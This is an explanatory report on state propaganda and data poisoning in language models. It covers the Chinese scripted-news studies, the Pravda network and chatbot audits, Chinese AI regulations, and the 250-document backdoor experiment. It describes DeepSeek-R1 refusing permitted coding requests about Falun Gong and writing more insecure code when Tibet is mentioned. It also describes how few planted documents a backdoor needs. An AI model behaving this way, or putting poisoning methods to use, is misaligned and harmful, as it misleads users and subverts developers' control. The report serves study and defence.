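The experiment with Llama 2 fits this account. The model trained on scripted news changed most when the questions were in simplified Chinese, the script of the training articles. Its answers also changed in traditional Chinese, Japanese and, more weakly, Korean. These languages are listed in order of how many tokens they share with simplified Chinese, from most to least. English answers changed as well, so the separation between languages is only partial.

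Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it produces a lot of text, repeats its key ideas in consistent wording, and writes in a language that is scarce in training data and used mainly in one country. Chinese state media meet the first two conditions better than the third, since the web has plenty of Chinese text. A small country like Taruvia could meet the third far more easily. They also examined public-health information about 41 vaccine schedules in more than 59 countries. The results suggested that institutions other than state media can influence models, and again that it matters whether a language is used mainly in one country.

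### The same question in two languages

If Chinese training text affects Chinese answers most, a commercial model exposed to state media should praise China's government more in Chinese than in English. The fourth study tested this on GPT-3.5. Waight and colleagues registered their plan in advance, asked each question in both languages, and translated the answers into a common language. Nine research assistants then chose the answer that reflected better on its subject, without knowing which prompt language had produced each one. They chose the Chinese-prompted answer 75.3% of the time on 70 questions about China and 52.8% of the time on 191 questions about other subjects, the latter close to the 50% expected from guessing.

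The team then tested more models, using language models to judge the answers. The Chinese-prompted answer was more favourable to China in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. The gap was wider in the larger Anthropic model than in the smaller one, and wider in GPT-4o than in GPT-3.5, so these results show no sign that it shrinks as models get bigger. All four models are now old, but the team reports reproducing the result with models that were current at publication. Readers can browse the answers on the paper's companion site.

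This study shows that the answers differ only on certain subjects, but it doesn't show why. Chinese people may write more warmly about China than foreigners do, even without prompting from the state, and English-language journalism may be unusually harsh. The developers may also have tuned their models differently in the two languages.

The answers about other countries are some evidence against national pride as the only explanation. Several models also gave more positive answers about Russia and North Korea when asked in Chinese, but showed no clear pattern for Britain or the United States. Patriotism would not obviously produce positive answers about North Korea, whereas positive press coverage of friendly governments might. But Chinese citizens who read that coverage could have adopted the same views and posted them online, and the audit can't separate the effect of their posts from that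 of the newspapers.

For reference, the team also compared answers from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese company's model. DeepSeek's answers were more favourable to China for 99% of the prompts. The two models are evidently far from interchangeable, although this figure again measures how often one model's answer was more favourable, not by how much.

The fifth study used questions from real users, because questions written by researchers can be artificial. It drew 822 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All the prompts mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. Every commercial model tested gave more favourable answers in Chinese than in English.

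Real users therefore probably see the difference, though not necessarily often. The authors estimate that 1.7% of the Chinese WildChat conversations opened with a question or request about Chinese politics. In a hand-checked sample of 98 such conversations, almost half the users wanted ChatGPT to write something, typically an essay or a document for work, and only 29 wanted an answer. Someone who requests an essay in Chinese about the Communist Party may well need an approving one, so part of the gap could come from answers that correctly fit the user's situation.

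### Thirty-seven countries

The sixth study tested whether the pattern holds outside China. Waight and colleagues selected 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their official national language. They asked four models about each country, its institutions and its leaders, in that language and in English, and a language model judged which answer was more favourable. They compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index, a yearly rating by the campaign group Reporters Without Borders. The less free a country's press, the more likely the answer in its own language was to be more favourable than the one in English.

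The finding is a correlation across 37 countries, only six of which (India, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan, Türkiye and Vietnam) are in the worst category for press freedom. In the countries with the freest press, the two GPT models tended to answer less favourably in the local language than in English. Some of the correlation therefore comes from free media criticising their own countries, and would exist even if controlled media had no effect.

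The authors ruled out several simpler explanations. If models were simply more positive in certain languages, their answers about the United States and China would also be more positive in those languages. Questions about those two countries did not generally show this pattern, although answers about China were somewhat more positive in the languages of less free countries. The result was largely unchanged when Spanish or Chinese replaced English as the language of comparison, except for Claude Sonnet with Chinese. About a quarter of the prompts concerned individual leaders, including opposition leaders, so a positive answer did not always favour the regime, but the authors report that the pattern held across types of prompt.

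Political culture is harder to rule out. Where journalists cannot criticise the president, other people may also keep quiet, out of fear or conviction. If they are afraid, the state is still responsible, but not through its newspapers. The GPT-5.5 audit described in Good Authority found the same relationship in a newer model, which makes it less likely to be a quirk of early chatbots but doesn't distinguish between these causes.

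Waight and colleagues think any influence of state media on models has so far been unintentional, and the dates support this view. The scripted articles run from 2012 to 2022, and ChatGPT appeared only in the last weeks of that period, so the scriptwriters were addressing Chinese newspaper readers. Waight and colleagues worry about what comes next, because a government that learns its newspapers can change foreign chatbots' answers has a new reason to publish more.

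### State media in 114 languages

Nobody has a collection of scripted articles like China's for most countries, so a wider survey has to identify state media by outlet. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) did this in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* to build a dataset called WorldStateMedia. They began with State Media Monitor, a database that rates how far governments control media companies. A language model suggested web addresses for the outlets, and people checked them. The team then extracted every page at those addresses from FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two public training datasets made from Common Crawl. After dropping countries and languages with few pages, they had 118 million articles from 136 countries in 114 languages. About half are repeats from different crawls, which the team kept because developers' datasets contain them too.

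The share of FineWeb-2 pages that comes from state outlets varies widely by language. It is only 0.2% for Chinese and 1.0% for Russian, because so many other people publish in those languages. It is much higher for small languages.

| Language | Pages from state media | Share of those pages from government-controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
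| Norwegian (Nynorsk) | 7.7% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% |
| Hausa | 7.0% | 2.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |

"State media" here includes public broadcasters with editorial independence, such as the BBC, which is why Norway scores so high without any tampering. Each language's share also combines outlets from every government that publishes in it. The database now classes the US Agency for Global Media as controlled, and that agency funds Radio Free Asia and Radio Free Europe, which have published in Uyghur and Belarusian and are critical of the Chinese and Belarusian governments. About a tenth of Uyghur pages come from controlled outlets, but they cannot all be attributed to China.

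In another respect the figures are probably too low, because Li and colleagues count only pages at an outlet's own address. The *Nature* study counted copied text wherever it appeared and found 1.64% in Chinese. If official phrasing spreads in Belarusian or Khmer as it does in Chinese, counting pages by address will miss most of it.

State media make up only about 0.2% to 0.6% of English pages in each crawl, but the mix of outlets has changed. Controlled outlets supplied 39% of English state-media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Independent outlets had the majority until 2016, after which controlled outlets more than doubled their pages. From late 2024, pages from independent outlets fell several-fold, which Li and colleagues attribute to publishers blocking crawlers. Such blocking leaves government-controlled outlets with a larger share of the remaining news. The 39% and 93% figures apply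 2025 ratings to every year; with the 2022 ratings, the share rises from 33% to 82%.

When only two sides write about a topic, the volume of their writing can matter as much as its share. The dataset has 215,984 English articles from outlets controlled by Russia and 4,066 from outlets controlled by Ukraine. On most topics about Crimea, Russian outlets supplied 95% to 99% of the factual statements that the team extracted. Some of the Russian articles say Crimea "rejoined" Russia, while Ukrainian ones describe an annexation.

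Li and colleagues also tested how retrieving such articles affects a model's answers. They asked four models which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to, in the languages of the countries that claim it. In one condition, a question in Russian, for example, retrieved only articles from Russian outlets. In another, the model searched the state media of all the claimants together.

Retrieving one country's outlets shifted answers towards that country's claims. The effect was strongest with English articles, which governments write largely for foreigners, and answers were then least consistent across languages. Searching all the claimants' media made answers more consistent but not more accurate, as measured by agreement with Wikipedia. Across 16 combinations of model and source, agreement fell in eight, rose in two and barely moved in six. Retrieving from Wikipedia raised agreement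 in seven cases out of eight, but that comparison is close to circular.

This experiment is evidence about search tools and not about training, and the models are older ones, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B.

### Pretraining or post-training?

A different line of research attributes political preferences mainly to post-training. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared seven open-weight base models, which have had only pretraining, with the chat models that the same companies made from them. They gave each model short scenarios, such as one country shooting down another's aircraft in its airspace, and asked which country had acted more justifiably. For each pair of countries they measured

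$$\log P(A) - \log P(B)$$

where $P(A)$ and $P(B)$ are the probabilities that the model gives to the two possible answers. A score of 0 means no preference. To cancel out effects of wording, they swapped the order and roles of the countries, asked the opposite question as well, and kept the 31 scenarios out of 79 in which the preference usually reversed as it should.

Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 changed most. The base model scored −0.15 on favouring China, which is indistinguishable from neutral, and the chat model scored +2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1. Six of the seven families shifted in the direction that Bladon and Bent associate with the developer's home. For the three Western companies, this means only that their models became less favourable to China. Three of the four Chinese companies' models moved towards China, but only Qwen ended up clearly favouring it. If each shift were equally likely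 to go either way, a split at least as lopsided as six to one would occur 12.5% of the time. A test that also uses the size of the shifts gives stronger evidence for the pattern, with a p-value of 0.032.

Qwen's preference also depends on the form of the question. The headline figure describes immediate answers. When the chat model explained its reasoning in a sentence or two before choosing, its score dropped to +0.84 and its actual choices split almost evenly. The preference is still real in some form, since it persisted when the wording changed and extended to invented countries with Chinese-sounding names.

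The two research teams disagree less than the title *It's the Humans, Not the Data* implies. In their Llama 2 experiment, Waight and colleagues varied the pretraining text and kept the post-training the same. Bladon and Bent took the pretraining as given and studied the effect of post-training, which also uses data that people choose. Each design can detect one cause but can reveal little about the other, so both teams can be right.

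Waight and colleagues asked about leaders, institutions and political systems, which Chinese propaganda covers intensively, while Bladon and Bent asked about incidents between countries and deliberately left out Taiwan, Tiananmen, Xinjiang and Hong Kong. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that a base model could hold preferences that their forced choice doesn't reveal, and that post-training might partly make existing preferences visible. Their models are also small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

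Bladon and Bent's results on language appear to conflict most sharply with the *Nature* audits, which depend on models favouring China more in Chinese, but they are consistent with the *Nature* account. It predicts a language effect before post-training, and all seven base models became more favourable to China when the scenarios were in Chinese, by amounts ranging from 0.06 to 0.81. Five of the seven chat models also did, though the chat models' shifts were not reliably larger than those of the base models (p = 0.66).

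This support is fragile because the researchers distrust the readings from two of the seven base models, and most of the other shifts are small. They also had Claude translate the scenarios in the style of Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, so the questions may have influenced the answers by sounding like official news. Still, the figures are compatible with the idea that pretraining makes answers differ by language, while post-training moves a particular company's model up or down in all languages.

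Other evidence suggests that both pretraining and post-training matter. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) compared political positions in the training data of three open-source model families with the models' own positions on eight policy issues. The correlation was 0.88, and the pretraining data contained 1.7 to 2.7 times as much politically aligned content as the post-training data. A correlation over eight issues can't establish which stage shaped the models' positions, and a small set of rated answers may influence a model more per example than a large crawl does.

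Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, post-trained models on survey answers from pairs of American groups that disagree, such as Democrats and Republicans, mixing each pair's answers in eleven proportions. When the models answered without reasoning first, they exaggerated the majority view, so a 70% majority in the training examples became a larger majority in the models' answers. Letting them reason first reduced this exaggeration. A company could therefore produce a slanted model unintentionally because its sample answers were somewhat uneven. Bladon and Bent likewise say they cannot tell whether the slant in Qwen is deliberate or a side effect.

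Liu and colleagues then tried to remove the preferences they had created. Another round of training on balanced sample answers returned the model to neutral. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, left most of the preference in place when the pairs were balanced. Some training sequences that included reinforcement learning could not restore neutrality with any mixture of training data. Because the researchers had planted the preferences in post-training, the experiment doesn't show whether these methods could remove a slant from pretraining. It gives a reason to doubt that ordinary post-training will remove an earlier slant.

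A government with no authority over a foreign developer can usually reach pretraining more easily than post-training, even if post-training explained most of the preferences in Chinese companies' own models. Properly separating the effects of the two stages would require training otherwise identical models with and without state media, giving each several kinds of post-training, and questioning all of them in more than one language. Waight and colleagues judged it too expensive to train many models from scratch on different data mixtures. Bladon and Bent suggest starting with open models whose developers release copies from each stage.

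Comparing answers across languages may also stop working as a test. Waight and colleagues warn that a company could remove the difference between Chinese and English answers by translating every question behind the scenes, or by extensive fine-tuning. Audits would find no difference even though the scripted articles were still in the training data.

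## Reported campaigns, and audits of models built under state rules

Some newer operations seem to have been aimed at AI systems from the start, unlike China's scripted newspaper articles. The best known is the Pravda network. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, exposed it in February 2024.

Pravda's websites publish very little original material. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes them as aggregators of Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* counts 150 domains and about 3.6 million articles in 2024. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* reports that a journalist at the German broadcaster NDR traced 80% of the German site's sources to Telegram channels. The site had published over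 800,000 articles in three years, an average of about 730 a day, but it published only about 100 a day in June 2026.

### Who the material is for

The first argument about Pravda's purpose was based on the design of its sites. The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, found the sites so awkward for people to use that it concluded machines were the likely audience. It repeats this judgement in *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?*. DFRLab adds that the sites' crawler settings and complete page directories make them easy to copy in bulk. But anyone who wants traffic from Google sets up a site the same way. Centrum.cz identifies the network's founder as Yevgeny Shevchenko, a Crimean web developer. He has a background in search-engine optimisation and might have built such sites before chatbots existed.

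The most quoted statement of intent comes from John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reports that he told a conference of Russian officials in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". *Russian propaganda network Pravda tricks 33% of AI responses in 49 countries* (Euromaidan Press, 2025) quotes him complaining that existing models had all learned from Western media. His remarks show that the idea was circulating among Russian officials, but not that he ran Pravda or that its operators shared his plan.

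Leaked planning documents are better evidence of intent, though they come from a different Russian organisation. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes files from the Social Design Agency, a private Moscow company under American, British and EU sanctions. In "Project 2026", the company planned Wikipedia-style reference sites, news outlets and fake think tanks to influence how people and chatbots understand politics. According to Lautman's *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies*, which relays the same reporting, one proposal was a reference site with invented criminal allegations against Armenia's prime minister before an election, and a German operation involved more than 200,000 web pages and monthly quotas for influencing AI systems.

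A monthly quota for influencing AI is hard to explain as ordinary propaganda, but it is also the kind of thing a contractor promises a client. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) warn in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. The leaked files are mostly proposals, chats and screenshots, which are poor evidence of results.

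Governments friendly to the West buy similar services. In September 2025 the American firm Clock Tower X registered as a foreign agent working for Israel, under a contract worth $6 million. Its filing with the US Justice Department listed ordinary advertising work, along with websites and content intended to affect how GPT models frame their answers. Like the secret Russian plans, this public contract is evidence of intent but doesn't show that any model changed.

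### What the chatbot audits measured

Sadeghi and Blachez of NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated false narratives from the Pravda network 33% of the time. This figure made the network famous. According to The Decoder, the chatbots debunked the narratives in 48.2% of cases and gave inconclusive answers in 18.2%.

Alyukov and colleagues found a much lower rate a few weeks later. On 22 April 2025, they put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 from Manchester and Bern, with four runs of each chatbot in each city. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support the false claim.

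Most of the difference probably comes from the questions. Alyukov and colleagues adapted five of their 13 questions from NewsGuard's report, but asked all 13 neutrally, as in "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" NewsGuard puts each claim to a chatbot as a neutral question, a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and a request from someone who wants to spread it. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* calls this "a feature, not a bug", because real users often have an agenda.

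That defence is fair if the aim is to find out what a propagandist can get from a chatbot. But the 33% is then a poor estimate of what an ordinary reader sees, and an even poorer measure of poisoning. A leading question already contains the false claim, so a chatbot can repeat it even if it was never exposed to Pravda's content.

Alyukov and colleagues also say that NewsGuard didn't publish all its prompts or its coding scheme, and that it confused repeating a claim with flagging one as disinformation. NewsGuard's breakdown does have a separate category for debunking, so the alleged confusion must concern borderline answers, which outsiders can't check without the coding scheme. Their own test is also limited, because it used four chatbots where NewsGuard used ten, and three of its 13 questions concerned broad claims that the mainstream press had widely debunked.

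Later audits vary just as much. Euronews (2025) reports that in an August 2025 audit, NewsGuard tested ten false claims from the news in the same three styles. The Decoder reports that the rate of false answers rose from 18% to 35% in a year, while refusals fell from 31% to zero as the chatbots gained live web search. The share of answers that debunked the claims must therefore have risen too, from about 51% to 65%.

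The British think tank Demos tested five models on claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian organisation under EU sanctions. The test produced 3,000 responses (Miller, *AI Manipulation*). According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), about one in six responses supported or amplified the claims, 31% used them without mentioning their source, and 52% refuted them.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test that the American broadcaster ran with NewsGuard in July 2026. They took 15 recent false narratives from Russia, China and Iran and wrote a neutral and a leading question about each. Six chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time. All six rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

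NPR also compared chatbots with ordinary web search, which the earlier audits had not done. It counted a search engine as failing if the only relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. By a comparable standard of complete failure, the chatbots failed less often than the search engines, while the AI summaries above search results failed more often. A reader who switches from a chatbot to a search engine because of Pravda may therefore be worse off.

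The Global Disinformation Index (GDI) studies risky news sites. For its *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), it deliberately chose the hardest cases, topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets barely cover. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated the contested claim in about 70% of 128 answers.

| Audit | What the chatbots had to answer | Answers that repeated or failed to reject the claim |
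|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | 15 Pravda narratives, some prompts leading or malicious | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 neutral questions | 5% |
| NewsGuard's August 2025 audit, as told by The Decoder | 10 false claims in the news, some prompts leading or malicious | 35% |
| Demos, as told by InternetUA | Claims from one sanctioned Russian organisation | About 17%, and another 31% without the origin |
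| NPR, July 2026 | 15 narratives from three countries, half the prompts leading | About 25%, including muddled answers |
| GDI, October 2026 | Topics with almost no mainstream coverage | About 70%, many with attribution or a caveat |

This table can't show a trend over time, because every row uses different questions and most count failures differently. GDI's 70% includes answers that attribute a claim to the Russian defence ministry and say it is unconfirmed, which many readers would consider good answers. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it (about 20% of all its answers), and Mistral did so in 48% (about 34% of all its answers).

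These chatbots generally had web search, so the audits mainly measure retrieval. Sadeghi and Blachez themselves describe Pravda as infiltrating the data that chatbots retrieve. Demos also studied false material on the live web. Miller points out that such material works "without touching the model at all".

Audits also can't show how often real users see such answers. The American Sunlight Project estimates that EU users receive at least 500,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine every month. The project first multiplies each country's population by the share of people who get news from chatbots and treats the result as monthly visits, which assumes one visit per person per month. It then takes Ukraine's share of news interest from Google Trends. The total could be too high or too low by a large factor.

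### Missing sources

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda citations to data voids, which are topics that reliable sources barely cover. When a user asks about one, the search tool returns whatever exists. The study's results fit this explanation. Broad questions, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, produced no Pravda citations in 96 answers. Questions about NewsGuard's narrower claims produced 14 in 160, and questions modelled on stories found only in Pravda, such as one about 13 Pentagon laboratories in Armenia, produced 20 in 160.

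The explanation works for the citations but less well for the false answers. Copilot accounted for 28 of the 34 citations and Grok-2 for the other six. Gemini never cited Pravda, yet it gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim. Those answers may have come from other websites or Gemini's weights, or Gemini may have invented them. The study, which describes itself as preliminary, wasn't designed to distinguish between these possibilities and acknowledges that it can't rule out invention.

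Their case against deliberate manipulation is weaker still. They reason that if Pravda had influenced the chatbots, its sites would turn up in answers to all kinds of questions. But someone who floods the web with text should expect to succeed first on topics nobody else is writing about. The researchers accept that a campaign could target these data voids, but reply that Pravda mass-translates pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject. That is a good reason to doubt careful targeting, but an aggregator that copies everything will still fill some voids by accident. Riddle also finds the two sets of results compatible in its commentary on the dispute. Pravda's operators put the pages online, and a lack of good sources lets those pages reach the top of the results.

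GDI's example of a void is the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Russian state media said in July 2026 that Russian troops had taken it, and mainstream outlets did not cover the claim. Asked about the claim eight times, Mistral sometimes presented it as fact and sometimes said there was no evidence for it. Claude reported the Russian ministry's statement and added that it could find no independent confirmation.

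GDI then tried blocking 191 known sites from Claude's search. The number of answers drawing on those sites fell from 30 of 34 to one, but the number agreeing with the claim barely changed. It was 10 of 34 in one condition and 13 in the other, a difference too small to interpret. The same story may have spread to sites that weren't on the list.

### Counting citations

*AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), examines which sources chatbots cite, not whether their answers are true. FDD is a hawkish Washington think tank that strongly supports Israel and is hostile to the governments of Iran, Russia and China. In October and November 2025, its researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about 180 questions on Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan, each ending with an instruction to cite sources. State-aligned media appeared in 57% of the responses.

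Much of that depends on how one classifies Al Jazeera, which the chatbots cited more than any other news outlet. FDD counts it as propaganda because the Qatari government provides most of its funding, the ruling family runs it and Qatar restricts the press. Classifying it as a news organisation with a point of view would give a far lower total. The researchers classified all the outlets themselves and put Al Jazeera, Turkey's Anadolu Agency and Russia's Pravda network under one label.

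The findings on Russian sources depend less on that choice. Pravda and the Russian news agency TASS appeared in citations for 20% of the neutrally worded questions about Ukraine. When Claude answered one about casualty figures, it cited Pravda, which didn't appear in the first 100 Google results for the same words. That question is less obscure than those in Alyukov and colleagues' study, so a lack of other sources can't fully explain why Pravda appears. A search tool's ranking and newspapers' blocking of AI crawlers may also matter.

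A citation is poor evidence that the source influenced the answer. FDD acknowledges that answers were often more balanced than the pages they linked to. FDD also attributes the citations partly to what the models learned in training, but didn't test that.

### What reached Common Crawl

DFRLab, a research unit at the Atlantic Council in Washington, looked for the same campaigns in training data. Common Crawl held 37 articles from Pravda's English-language site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. But each monthly crawl contains about two billion items, so all 40,000 articles would make up only 0.002% of one crawl. DFRLab predicts that the articles will "almost certainly" skew future models on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. This seems more plausible for a village like Volnoye than for the war as a whole, because models have plenty of other text about the war.

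A developer's filters may still drop an archived article, so DFRLab also tested Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open-weight model from Meta. As in the phrase test by Waight and colleagues, its researchers gave the model the opening of a known text and checked whether it continued with the rest. A base model suits this test better than a commercial chatbot because it has had no post-training to make it behave like an assistant.

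Llama completed, almost word for word, a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times that year. The completion is strong evidence that Llama's training data included the text, either from RT's site or from copies elsewhere, but not that Llama would present the claim as true.

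DFRLab got no such result for Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian operation that dev.ua links to the Social Design Agency, the company behind Project 2026. Common Crawl archived nearly 10,000 pages from the operation's site "Reliable Russian News" during 2023, but Llama reproduced none of the articles tested. DFRLab infers that the archived pages were not in Llama's training data, and Meta's filters may have removed them. But Llama may also have been trained on the articles and not memorised them because they recurred too rarely.

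Glassbridge is the name Google gave in 2024 to a group of Chinese public-relations firms that distribute state media under other guises. It failed because many of its sites load each article with a script after the page opens, and Common Crawl's software doesn't run scripts. DFRLab's spot checks of the archived pages found no article text.

Press releases on Glassbridge domains load normally, and Llama could reproduce one almost word for word, about an Iraq War documentary from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. But Llama may have learned it elsewhere, because the release also went out through PR Newswire, a commercial service that supplies many websites. The two political texts that Llama could reproduce thus both came from openly state-owned broadcasters.

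No one has yet tested Pravda in this way. Llama's training data ends in December 2023, and almost a year later Common Crawl held only 37 English Pravda articles. Llama had almost nothing to memorise, so its failure to recite a Pravda article would be no evidence that newer models haven't learned from the network. A proper test needs a large base model trained on crawls from 2025 or later, and developers publish few of these models. Until someone runs that test, the claim that Pravda has changed any model's weights is a conjecture, although its articles are now in crawl data that could change them.

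### Rules for domestic models

A government with authority over a developer can influence its models directly, without waiting for a crawler to collect planted text. China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" and ban output that incites subversion or damages national unity. In February 2024, the national cybersecurity standards committee issued a technical document that translated these rules into numerical requirements. A national standard based on it took effect in November 2025.

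The 2024 document covers training data as well as answers. Before using a source, a developer must inspect a sample and reject the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", a category whose first listed item is violations of core socialist values. The developer also needs two banks of test questions. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions in one bank and at most 5% of those in the other, which covers subjects such as China's political system, national image and history.

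A Chinese model can comply with state rules by declining to discuss the 1989 massacre at Tiananmen Square and by answering questions about the political system in approved terms. We should therefore expect a compliant model to refuse some subjects and answer favorably on others, even without any secret instruction.

These rules cover services offered to the public in China and don't apply to someone who downloads the weights in Canada. But a developer has little reason to pay for training a second model for export, so users abroad are likely to get weights prepared with the Chinese tests in mind.

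Other governments influence models through less direct rules. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model for European languages whose developers excluded websites under EU sanctions, including Pravda's, and filtered Russian-language text by topic. They disclosed these choices and explained their reasons, so users can judge them. In the United States, a July 2025 executive order limits which models federal agencies may buy, on grounds of ideological neutrality. Companies can still sell other models to everyone else, but the order gives them a reason to change how a model answers political questions.

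### Tests of models made under those rules

In August 2026 NewsGuard compared seven Chinese chatbots with ten Western ones on false claims that favour China. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports that the Chinese chatbots failed to debunk the claims 53% of the time, against 24% for the Western ones. The main cause was refusal to answer. The 53% combines refusals, which leave the user uninformed, with answers that tell the user something false.

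*Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026), published a month earlier by the same authors, counts false answers separately. The Chinese chatbot DeepSeek repeated false claims in 30% of its answers in English and 50% in Mandarin. Each percentage is based on only 20 answers, so the gap between the languages is four answers. DeepSeek had the worst combined score, at 40%, but two Western chatbots, Mistral's and You.com's, were just behind at 38%. Bad sources can evidently produce nearly the same error rate in chatbots from companies that no Chinese regulator controls. In one case, Microsoft's Copilot cited AmigoNews, an English-language site that Viginum had traced to employees of Chinese state media.

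Russia's national chatbots have attracted less study. Centrum.cz reports that Alice, from the Russian company Yandex, supported Kremlin propaganda in 86% of its answers in Russian. As with the Chinese chatbots, an audit of the finished product can't separate the effects of the model's training from those of Yandex's filters and search results. That distinction matters abroad because a company that builds on published weights inherits the training but not the filters or search engine.

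In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department's standards institute, ran DeepSeek's published models on its own servers. It found that they repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models it used for comparison. The ratio doesn't show how often the models did this, and CAISI belongs to a government that wants American models to dominate the market. But because CAISI hosted the models itself, the live filters on DeepSeek's own service can't explain the result.

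CAISI later found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was heavily censored in Chinese but much less so in English, Spanish and Arabic. Cursor built its coding model on a later Kimi release, and a company that does this could miss inherited censorship if it tests only in English.

The American security company CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that political words in a request could also affect the code a model writes. It ran the published weights of DeepSeek-R1, released that January. The researchers combined 50 programming tasks with 121 variations in context and tried each combination five times. With no added context, 19% of R1's programs had serious security flaws. When the request said the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2% did.

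CrowdStrike described this as an increase of almost 50%, although it was closer to 43%. Each variation had 250 answers, so the difference is about 20 flawed programs, and the largest rise among 121 variations will be partly due to chance. R1's refusals are harder to attribute to chance. It refused to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, 45% of the time, sometimes after writing a full plan for the program in its visible reasoning. CrowdStrike ran the weights alone, so the refusals had to come from training.

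If the effect on code is real, it resembles a weak backdoor triggered by the name of a place or group. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that training R1 to satisfy Chinese rules gave certain names negative associations, which then affected unrelated tasks. A more mundane possibility is that mentioning a small or persecuted organisation may lead R1 to imitate the amateur code that appears in similar contexts in its training data.

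R1 1776 could help to separate these explanations. The American company Perplexity released this version of R1 in February 2025, after training it further to remove the political censorship. If the retrained model answers freely about Tibet but still writes worse code for a Tibetan customer, removing the refusals hasn't removed whatever causes the flaws.

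## Experiments on how much tampered data is enough

CrowdStrike could measure how DeepSeek-R1 behaves when a request mentions Tibet, but it could not determine which training documents caused that behavior or whether half as many would have had the same effect. To answer such questions, researchers have to train models themselves on a chosen amount of tampered text.

Suppose the Taruvian government gets 250 tampered documents into the 10 million on which TaruLM trains, or 0.0025% of the corpus. A foreign developer then pools the Taruvian text with text from everywhere else, and the same 250 make up 0.000025% of the resulting billion documents. If an attack requires a certain share of the data, the government would have to place 25,000 documents in the pooled corpus to restore the original share. If it requires a certain number of documents, the global model is as exposed as TaruLM.

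### How a controlled experiment works

The experimenter trains at least two models with the same architecture, amount of data and training schedule, but adds tampered documents to the data of only one. The experimenter then tests every model for a behaviour defined in advance, using the same prompts, none of which appear in the tampered text. The comparison with an untampered model matters because untampered models have leanings too, like those that Graf and colleagues found between rival companies.

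Testing a backdoor requires two more comparisons. Researchers run the tampered model without the trigger to measure the false trigger rate, and the clean model with the trigger to see whether the trigger alone causes odd behaviour. Careful teams also repeat each training run with a different random seed, since chance affects what a model learns. All this multiplies the cost of training, so nearly all the models below are much smaller than commercial ones.

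### The 250-document study

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) reports the largest such experiment in pretraining, by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 tampered documents scattered at random through the data. Each model normally received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for making good use of computing power, so the largest trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The team also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text. It trained each of the 24 combinations three times with different random seeds, producing 72 models.

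The planted behaviour was to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each tampered document began as an ordinary text and turned into random tokens after the trigger. To measure gibberish, the team used perplexity, which for a text of $n$ tokens is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\right)$$

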